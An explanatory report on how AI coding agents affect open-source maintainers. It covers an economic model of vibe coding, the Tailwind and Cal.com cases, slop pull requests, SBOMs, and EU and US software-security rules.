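Suppose the maintainer of a library that splits long lists into pages also sells page designs, which he advertises in the documentation. A programmer building an online shop might once have found the library through a search, read the documentation and bought a design. Now she asks an AI agent to build the shop, and it installs the library without her noticing. The maintainer gains a user, but she never sees his advertisement. Maintainers who sell consulting or a hosted version of their software can lose customers in the same way.

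The maintainer's reputation can suffer too, since a developer using an AI tool may never learn the library's name, let alone the maintainer's. AI tools do help some projects find users. RedMonk's *Why ChatGPT Recommends Your Competitor* (2026) discusses research by the consultant Adam DuVander, who tracks which developer tools ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini recommend and finds that their choices often differ. But a maintainer gains little recognition when the recommendation goes to an agent in the middle of a task.

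If the shop shows an empty third page, the agent may work around the bug in the shop's own code without the maintainer ever hearing about it. He also gets fewer questions from beginners, which used to help him find confusing documentation, and talks less with people who used the library in ways he hadn't thought of.

Feedback can also grow. De Icaza's users now send him fixes where they once sent only complaints, and curl has more contributors than ever. A project can therefore have fewer visitors but more pull requests, which leaves its maintainer with less appreciation and more contributions to check. Maintainers who need the software themselves, or whose employers pay them to maintain it, have reasons to continue that don't depend on visitors.

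### An economic model of vibe coding

Koren, Békés and colleagues (2026), in *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source*, tried to work out where this leads. The four economists, from Central European University, Bielefeld University and the Kiel Institute for the World Economy, study vibe coding, in which a person tells an AI agent what to build and the agent selects and assembles the open-source packages. Their model has three decisions:

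1. A developer decides whether to start a project, without knowing how good it will be.
2. When the project is finished, she sees how good it is and decides whether to release it. Releasing it has a fixed cost, which covers packaging, documentation and upkeep. Better projects attract more users and each user brings her some reward, so she releases only projects above a certain quality.
3. Each user picks the package that suits them best, then decides whether to use it directly or through an AI agent.

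Developers keep starting projects until the reward they can expect only just covers the cost.

AI makes packages easier to use. It also makes new projects cheaper to develop, because developers build new software out of old software. But if only direct users bring maintainers money or reputation, as the economists assume, the average reward per user falls by 70% when 70% of use goes through AI.

Whether developers start as many projects as before depends on which change is larger. The economists show that the number holds up only if

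reward per user with AI / reward per user without AI ≥ (1 − v)^ω

Here v is the share of use that goes through AI. The exponent ω measures how far a fall in development costs can offset a lower reward, and it is about 0.1 with the paper's preferred values. It is small because the paper assumes that existing software makes up only a third of the inputs to a new project, with people's work making up the rest.

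In the paper's example, v is 0.7. The AI option makes a package about 49% more useful on average, which lowers the cost of a new project by 12%. The right-hand side of the condition is 0.3^0.1, or about 0.89, so the reward per user can fall by 11% before developers start fewer projects. A maintainer who used to earn $50,000 a year from a library's users would need about $44,300 from the same number of users, but would get $15,000.

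The table shows what the economists' formulas give for these values. The middle column is their short-run case, in which developers work with AI but everyone else still uses packages directly.

| Measure | Only developers use AI | 70% of all use goes through AI |
|---|---|---|
| Projects started | +16% | −74% |
| Projects released | No change | −70% |
| Average quality of released projects | +5% | −5% |
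| Benefit to users | +5% | −36% |

Users are worse off in the last column even though AI makes each package more useful. With 70% fewer packages to choose from, they are less likely to find one that fits, which by itself would cut their benefit by 55%. The help from AI multiplies the remaining 45% by 1.49, and the lower quality multiplies it by 0.95, leaving about 64% of the original benefit.

### Which assumptions drive the result

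The predicted decline in new projects results mainly from the assumption that AI-assisted users bring maintainers no reward. The economists calculate that developers would start as many projects as before if AI-assisted users brought 84% as much reward as direct users. The same would be true if 84% of maintainers' reward came from sources that don't depend on how people use the software, such as salaries and grants.

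Those targets are demanding, but they are for keeping up the number of new projects, which is a stricter test than keeping users as well off as before. By the same formulas, the reward per user could fall by 45% without leaving users worse off, because AI makes the remaining packages more useful. To limit the fall to 45%, AI-assisted users would need to contribute only about 35% as much as direct users, or 35% of the reward would have to come from elsewhere. That seems plausible for software that companies already pay people to maintain.

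The loss to users also depends on how easily they can replace one package with another. The economists assume that people switch between direct and AI-assisted use of a package more readily than they switch between packages. If both kinds of switching were equally easy, the help from AI would exactly offset the loss from having fewer packages to choose from. Nobody has measured how replaceable open-source packages are, so the economists use a figure from a study of video games and consoles. They argue that packages are harder to replace than games, which would make the loss larger than the figure implies. Their argument is plausible for a database, but less so for a small library that an agent could rewrite in an afternoon.

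The model also assumes that project quality is random, so when developers start fewer projects, users lose excellent ones as well as mediocre ones. In practice, the projects that large companies pay for would probably survive. If the lost projects mainly had few users, the loss would be much smaller.

Finally, the model keeps two costs fixed: the cost of a developer's labour and the cost of releasing and maintaining a project. If AI halved both, users' loss under the model's formulas would be about 2% instead of 36%. If AI doubled the cost of release and maintenance but left labour costs unchanged, the loss would be about 51%. The forecast therefore depends heavily on whether AI reduces or increases maintainers' work, a question the economists don't try to answer.

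Their main proposal is that AI companies share subscription revenue with maintainers according to how often agents use each package, much as Spotify pays musicians. Masiero's news report on the paper, *Vibe Coding endangers the material basis for open-source projects*, describes this as a recommendation to make open-source software available only for a fee. But under the proposal, AI companies would pay the maintainers, and the software would stay free. The payments would be technically feasible because agents already keep records of what they install. However, the AI companies would have to agree to pay, and maintainers could try to inflate their usage counts.

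### Tailwind's lost sales

The economists' best example is Tailwind CSS, a free toolkit for styling web pages. Its creator, Adam Wathan, ran Tailwind Labs, which sold website templates to the toolkit's users. In January 2026 he said that Tailwind was more popular than ever, but that traffic to its documentation had fallen about 40% since early 2023 and the company's revenue was down close to 80%.

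Lost visitors probably don't explain the whole fall in revenue. If both falls cover the same period, the company kept 60% of its visitors and 20% of its revenue, so it earned only a third as much per visitor. One likely reason is that AI tools can now design a decent web page, which gives people less reason to buy a template. The model leaves out this competition. A maintainer who sells something AI can produce would lose income even if every user still read the documentation.

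Fewer people also ask questions about Tailwind on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, while downloads keep rising. Activity has fallen across the whole site, and Koren and colleagues cite a study which found that ChatGPT reduced it by about 25% within six months, compared with similar sites whose users had limited access to ChatGPT. This is good evidence that people ask each other less when they can ask an AI tool, but weaker evidence about maintainers, because they often weren't the ones answering and some may be glad to have fewer basic questions.

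On 9 September 2026, the e-commerce company Shopify took over Tailwind Labs. Wathan's *Tailwind Labs is joining Shopify* (2026) reported that people install Tailwind's toolkit more than 110 million times a week and said that Shopify would give it a stable home. According to Realtime JSer.info's *Tailwind Labs is joining Shopify* (2026), the toolkit keeps its permissive open-source licence, while the paid product, Tailwind Plus, will close to new customers.

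The income that depended on visitors failed, as the model predicts, but the software survived because a company that relies on it hired the team. The team now depends on a single employer, as Mozilla's Rust developers did before the layoffs.

### Why Cal.com closed its source

Cal.com, which makes software for scheduling appointments, published its code for five years before announcing on 14 April 2026 that it would stop. Pumfleet (2026), in *Cal.com is going closed source. Here's why*, gave "one simple reason: security", since AI tools can search public code for flaws. The company left a smaller open version, called Cal.diy, for hobbyists.

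It's FOSS agreed that the threat was real but pointed out that the code Cal.com ran for its customers had already diverged from the public version. Cal.com had rewritten important parts, including the code that handles logins and data, so closing the source changed less than it seemed to. Discourse, which makes forum software, rejected Cal.com's reasoning a few days later and kept its own code open.

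Cal.com may also have had a commercial motive. In *The value of open source*, Bleasel (2026) argues that companies offering a cheaper, open alternative to an established product are the most exposed to "slop forks", in which someone has an AI agent rebuild a program's behaviour without copying its code. Cal.com was his standard example. But Pumfleet didn't mention lost sales, so the closure is poor evidence that vibe coding had cut the company's income.

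Slop forks could still discourage companies from publishing code, because a licence covers the code but not what the program does. A developer at the database company Neon rebuilt its control panel in about half a day for around $100. In March, the maintainer of chardet, a Python library that detects how a text file is encoded, rewrote it with Claude and switched it to a licence with fewer conditions. The original author objected that the rewrite was not independent of the original. Bleasel cites two open-source lawyers who lean towards the maintainer's side, but no court has ruled.

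### Is maintainers' attention a commons?

The economists worry that projects will get too few visitors, while many maintainers complain that too many people send them work. Baltes and colleagues describe AI slop as a tragedy of the commons, an idea from a 1968 essay by the ecologist Garrett Hardin. Hardin imagined herders who share a pasture. Each herder keeps all the profit from an extra cow but shares the damage from its grazing with the others, so each has a reason to keep adding cows until the pasture is ruined. In open source, the shared resource is reviewers' time and expertise.

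Suppose 20 contributors share one reviewer. Sending a pull request without testing it saves a contributor two hours, but it delays all 20 by 12 minutes each, or four hours in total. The contributor who skips testing still gains 1 hour and 48 minutes. If all 20 do the same, each saves two hours but is delayed by four, for a net loss of two hours.

Reviewers' attention is like a common pasture in that it is limited and projects have traditionally let anyone draw on it. But maintainers can end this open access by closing their project to strangers, as tldraw's did, at the risk of losing newcomers.

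A reviewer also has new hours every week, unless exhaustion makes her quit, whereas overgrazed grass may take years to grow back. The damage is not yet widespread. Vanderose et al. found that maintainers had openly called pull requests slop in only 76 of 10,000 popular repositories.

The largest difference is who suffers. Hardin's herders ruin their own pasture, so they all have a reason to agree on limits. Someone who sends one careless pull request to improve a job application loses nothing if the maintainer later gives up. This is more like a factory dumping waste on a neighbour's land, a simple externality, which Baltes and colleagues also describe.

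The difference matters because Baltes and colleagues base their remedies on the work of Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who studied communities that kept shared resources healthy by setting and enforcing their own rules. One of her principles is that penalties should start small and grow. Baltes and colleagues suggest that maintainers first send back an incomplete contribution, and later limit how many pull requests people can have open if they keep breaking the rules. Growing penalties work only on people who return, and most of the 1,074 accounts that sent slop pull requests in the Namur data had sent just one, although a single account had sent 52.

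Ostrom's approach suits regular contributors better because they send most pull requests and suffer when reviews slow down. Many of them also work for companies, which could reserve working hours for review and count it in performance evaluations, another suggestion from Baltes and colleagues.

For strangers, it makes more sense to require evidence before anyone reads the code. Baltes and colleagues propose automatically running a bug fix's test on the old code, where it should fail. In the page-counting example, this would expose the useless test with 45 items without a reviewer having to do the arithmetic. The check would apply equally to handwritten and AI-written work.

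### Companies that report a benefit

In the Linux Foundation's *The State of Commercial Open Source 2026* (2026), 72% of 225 founders and leaders of companies built on open source said AI had helped their business overall. Among companies that changed their core product in response to AI, nearly twice as many opened it up as closed it, so Cal.com's decision to close its product appears to be the less common one.

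The sample probably overrepresents successful companies, because people whose companies had already failed were unlikely to answer. Respondents received a discount on the foundation's courses, according to its invitation to the *2026 COSS Survey* (2026). A "net positive" effect could also mean cheaper programming rather than more customers. Tailwind Labs, for example, could have written code faster while its sales collapsed. But selection bias would have to be severe to turn a general decline into 72% approval, so the result is strong evidence that AI is not ruining open-source businesses as a whole.

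This is consistent with the economists' model, which leaves out companies that sell software by subscription because they can charge for access however customers use the product. According to the Linux Foundation, most companies in the survey have two or more sources of revenue, and companies add sales teams for large customers as they grow. An executive who signs a support contract pays the same whether her programmers read the documentation or leave it to an agent. Unpaid maintainers have no such contract, and the survey didn't cover people who maintain software without a company.

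Some companies gain directly from agents. Bleasel notes that AI tools create more than 60% of new databases at Supabase, which sells hosting for an open-source database. Agents could run the software elsewhere, but they often choose the hosted version, which a company still has to operate. An AI-assisted user can therefore be worth as much to Supabase as a direct one, contrary to the economists' central assumption.

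Bleasel argues that open-source code was always free to copy, so its value must lie in other things. He lists the trust that comes from being able to read the code, the ability to fix it, the community around it, hosting, and the people who have spent years on the problem it solves. AI makes the ability to fix code more valuable, because an agent can now fix it for someone who can't program.

His best evidence is that AI companies are buying open-source projects whose code they could have copied for free, which suggests they value the people who maintain it. Anthropic bought Bun, which in its founder's words "makes $0 in revenue", and OpenAI announced a deal to buy Astral, which makes tools for Python programmers. A copy also still needs maintenance. The internet company Cloudflare rebuilt the web framework Next.js as Vinext, and the security firm Hacktron found 24 vulnerabilities in it in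 the first week. Cloudflare's agents still check Next.js every day for changes to follow.

This is a convincing answer to companies that fear being copied, but it is less reassuring to volunteers. Bun's and Astral's developers were well known and built tools that AI companies wanted. If open source is valuable because of the people behind it, users of a small library lose most of that value when its only maintainer stops hearing from them and loses interest, even though the code stays online and agents keep installing it.

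## How can an organisation tell whether the software it relies on is maintained?

When a library's only maintainer loses interest, the organisations that run it may not notice for years, because the code keeps working. According to Zorz's account of the ACM paper, perhaps the largest challenge for most institutions is finding out how their software is governed and maintained, and how secure it is, so that they can spot critical dependencies before something fails.

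Most institutions didn't choose the packages their software depends on. Suppose a town council hires a firm to build a website for booking sports halls. The firm's developers pick 40 packages, which depend on another 300. Nobody at the council has heard of most of them, and if the developers let an AI agent do the picking, they may not have either.

### What an SBOM contains

A software bill of materials (SBOM) gives the council a list of components to start from. *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), a guide from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and 17 partner agencies, sets out 17 fields that every SBOM should have. Eight of them describe each component. The table shows an invented entry for the page-counting library.

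| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Component name | pagecounter |
| Component version | 2.4.2 |
| Component producer | The pagecounter project |
| Component identifier | pkg:pypi/pagecounter@2.4.2 |
| Component licence | MIT |
| Hash algorithm | SHA-256 |
| Hash value | 9f2c…e41b |
| Dependency relationship | Needed by hall-booking 5.1 |

The hash value is a code calculated from the file, so it no longer matches if someone alters the file. The other nine fields describe the SBOM, including who made it, when and with which tool.

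This list is most useful when someone announces a flaw. If the flaw is in libcurl, the council can search its SBOMs for that name and find every listed copy, including those that suppliers have built into their own programs, which a security scanner may miss. If a program's SBOM is complete and doesn't list libcurl, the council can ignore the announcement for that program.

Many lists are incomplete. The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), a law on the security of digital products, will require SBOMs to cover at least the "top-level dependencies". In the earlier example of an online shop, such a list would include the payment library but could leave out the flawed encryption library underneath it. CISA's guide calls for every level but offers no test of whether a list is complete, though it suggests using other tools to look for missing components.

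None of the 17 fields records whether the software is maintained. If the page counter's only maintainer had quit in 2023, its entry in the table would be the same. The council can therefore use an SBOM to see which projects to investigate, but it has to look elsewhere for signs of neglect.

### Signs that someone looks after a component

One useful measure is the number of people who merged a pull request or published a release in the past year. The list of maintainers on a project's website is less reliable because it may include people who have left. The number of commits is even worse, because a program that updates dependencies can add hundreds a year to a project that nobody has looked at since 2024. A high share of automated commits doesn't prove neglect, however. AI agents made most of this year's commits to Balter's WordPress plugin, but he reads every change. The number of active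 maintainers can also mislead, because five people who all work for one company can lose their jobs on the same day.

The date of the last release is easy to find but hard to interpret. Software that does one small job, such as a page counter, may need no changes for years, so it can look abandoned when it is simply finished. The council's developers could check whether the counter works with the current version of Python and whether anyone has answered recent bug reports. An abandoned project can also look maintained if an automated system publishes monthly releases that only update its dependencies.

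Security advisories often show how long a project took to fix each flaw. A project's average response time across all reports can hide slow repairs, especially now that many projects receive false reports. If a project closes each of 45 false reports in one day but takes 90 days to fix each of five real flaws, its median response time is one day. An organisation can avoid this problem by looking only at confirmed flaws.

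The Cyber Resilience Act suggests that companies check a component's history of security updates and search public databases for known vulnerabilities. Both checks can mislead. A finished library may have had no updates because it needed none, and a library that nobody has examined will pass the database search. The maintainers of curl fix its vulnerabilities, yet the project has published dozens this year, partly because so many people are looking for them.

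Funding is harder to see from outside. A project with no donations may have three maintainers on company salaries, and a project with many sponsors may receive too little to pay for a day's work a month. A large grant may pay only for a new feature. An organisation learns most by finding out who pays for the maintainers' time and when that money could stop.

Finally, the council can check whether anyone could take over. A written succession plan is a good sign, but the named successor may have lost interest or may not have the password needed to publish a release. A recent release by a second person is better evidence, though it doesn't show that the person is trustworthy, as the xz backdoor proved.

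### Three dependencies, three decisions

Suppose the council's developers investigate three components of the booking website: the page counter, a calendar library that works out when halls are free, and a document reader that opens the insurance certificates sports clubs upload.

| | Page counter | Calendar library | Document reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who merged or released anything in the past year | 0 | 1 | 0 |
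| Last release | 4 years ago | 5 weeks ago | 2 weeks ago |
| Commits in the past year | 0 | 310 | 380, all automated |
| Security reports | None | Last flaw fixed in 40 days | Two unanswered for 8 months |
| Funding | None | $1,500 a year in donations | None |
| Second person able to publish releases | No | No | No |
| Work needed to replace it | 2 days | 60 days | 15 days |
| Decision | Accept the risk | Contribute staff time | Replace |

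The document reader is the most dangerous of the three, because it opens files from strangers and nobody is answering security reports. Yet it has the most recent release, and the page counter has the oldest. The council could copy the document reader's code and repair it, but its developers would then have to maintain a complicated program they don't understand. Replacing it would take 15 days at $600 a day, and the $9,000 cost is worth paying.

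The page counter has no active maintainer either, but it handles only two numbers, both from the council's own website. If it breaks, a developer can write a new one in two days. The council keeps a copy of the code and accepts the risk.

Replacing the calendar library would cost $36,000, and the new library might have the same weakness. The council asks the maintainer what would help. She has a full-time job and no time for more paid work, but she would welcome a second reviewer. The council offers her one day of a developer's time each month, which costs $7,200 a year. Five years of help would cost as much as replacing the library, and the developer could eventually learn to publish releases. If the maintainer had been a freelancer who turned down paid work to do reviews, the council would have done better to pay her.

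The council can't check all 340 packages, which would take more than eight weeks of full-time work at an hour each. It should start with those that handle data from strangers or would be hard to replace.

The checks can also add to maintainers' workload. If 500 organisations each send a maintainer questions that take ten minutes to answer, she spends about 83 hours replying. She could answer most of the questions at once by publishing a short statement of who maintains the project, who pays them and who could take over.

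### What European law requires

The Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software that companies supply commercially in the European Union. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and any flaw in their products that they learn attackers are exploiting. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page lists the deadlines: an early warning within 24 hours, a full notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix for a flaw, or within a month for an incident. The rules cover older products, even those the manufacturer no longer supports, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations*.

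The manufacturer must also tell affected users, so a customer should hear about an exploited flaw. But the reports go to the authorities and don't appear in a public register (ComplexDiscovery, *Cyber Resilience Act reporting starts Sept. 11 on an unfinished platform*, 2026), so a customer can't look up how often a supplier has had to file one.

Most of the act applies from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will then have to check the open-source components they use, draw up an SBOM and handle flaws throughout the product's support period. That period is at least five years, unless people are expected to use the product for less time. Manufacturers must tell buyers when it ends. They don't have to show buyers the SBOM, although the authorities can demand it.

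These duties also cover flaws in the product's components. If a library's maintainer has quit, a company that sells a product containing the library still has to deal with the library's flaws. This may be more useful to a software buyer than an SBOM, because the supplier can't use the maintainer's absence as an excuse.

The act also requires manufacturers to report flaws they find in a component to its maintainer, and to share any fix they have written. A working fix could save the maintainer work. But if 50 companies find the same flaw, the maintainer could receive 50 reports and several different fixes, much like the duplicates that overwhelmed the Linux kernel's security list.

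The act mostly exempts volunteers. It doesn't apply to people who contribute code to projects they aren't responsible for, or to maintainers who don't make money from their software. Maintainers keep the exemption if they accept donations without seeking a profit, but might lose it if they charge more for technical support than it costs them to provide. A maintainer who starts selling support to fund her reviews could therefore take on a manufacturer's legal duties.

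Foundations and other organisations that support open-source software meant for commercial use come under lighter rules as "stewards". They must have a security policy and cooperate with the authorities. Their reporting duties start on 11 December 2027, according to *Frequently Asked Questions* from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Manufacturers can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, though ComplexDiscovery interprets the rules to mean that these fines also start in December 2027. A correction published in July 2025 exempts stewards from fines.

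The European Commission's guidance of July 2026 explains when the Cyber Resilience Act covers open-source software. It has 67 practical examples, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026), but it isn't legally binding. OpenSSF has also published guides to the act for maintainers and stewards. A volunteer may still need to spend an evening reading to confirm that she has no duties under the act.

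### What US rules require

The US government has moved away from uniform rules for the software its agencies buy. Agencies previously had to obtain a standard form from producers of certain software vouching for their own security practices, according to Inside Government Contracts' *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (2026). Vought, the White House budget director, ended that requirement on 23 January 2026. In *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026), he called the old system "unproven and burdensome" and told each agency to set requirements that match its own risks.

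Agencies must still keep a complete inventory of their software. They may contractually require suppliers to provide an SBOM on request, but they don't have to. CISA's July guide creates no new requirements either. The memo covers only federal agencies, so separate rules may still apply to particular products, such as medical devices.

An unpaid maintainer who publishes no software bill of materials (SBOM) is usually breaking no rule. The EU requirement doesn't apply until December 2027 and falls on manufacturers, while the US memo leaves the choice to each agency. Zorz's statement that most open-source applications lack an SBOM "despite US and EU mandates" therefore makes projects sound more negligent than they are.

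### Who would do the extra work?

The ACM paper recommends that projects put more resources into documentation, packaging, fundraising and gathering requirements (working out what the software should do). There are good reasons to value this work, but the advice doesn't give anyone more time to do it. If a volunteer with five hours a week spends one hour on each of the four tasks, she has one hour left for reviews.

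Packaging is probably the easiest to justify. A project can automate its releases and have the same system generate an SBOM with each one, so most of the work comes at the start. A company that uses the software could lend an engineer to set this up. The maintainer would still have to review the result carefully, because anyone who controls the release system can send code to every user.

AI tools can draft documentation, and newcomers can improve it while they learn how the project works. Good documentation reduces repeated questions, but a maintainer has to check it, because a mistake stated confidently in the instructions can lead to more bug reports than a missing page.

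Gathering requirements could reduce the number of unwanted pull requests. If a project publishes a list of changes it wants and features it will never accept, contributors can check it before they ask an agent to write 2,000 lines. Users can do much of this work by describing what they need and testing early versions, but the maintainers still have to choose between conflicting requests themselves.

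Fundraising is a poor use of a lone volunteer's time. If she spends two hours a week on it and raises about $3,300 a year, the average for sponsored developers on GitHub, she gets about $32 an hour and loses time she could have spent on reviews. A foundation can spread the work over many projects, and a company that already knows it depends on a library can offer to pay without being asked.

The Cyber Resilience Act could also help companies share costs, because it lets the Commission set up voluntary programmes that assess the security of open-source software. A company that uses the software can pay for an assessment, which could then replace hundreds of separate questionnaires. These programmes were still at an early stage in early 2026, when Germany's information security office and the Free Software Foundation Europe ran a survey on how they could work, according to the Eclipse Foundation.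 Even if companies pay, the assessors will probably have questions that only the maintainer can answer, so the programmes will save the maintainer time only if many companies accept the same assessment.
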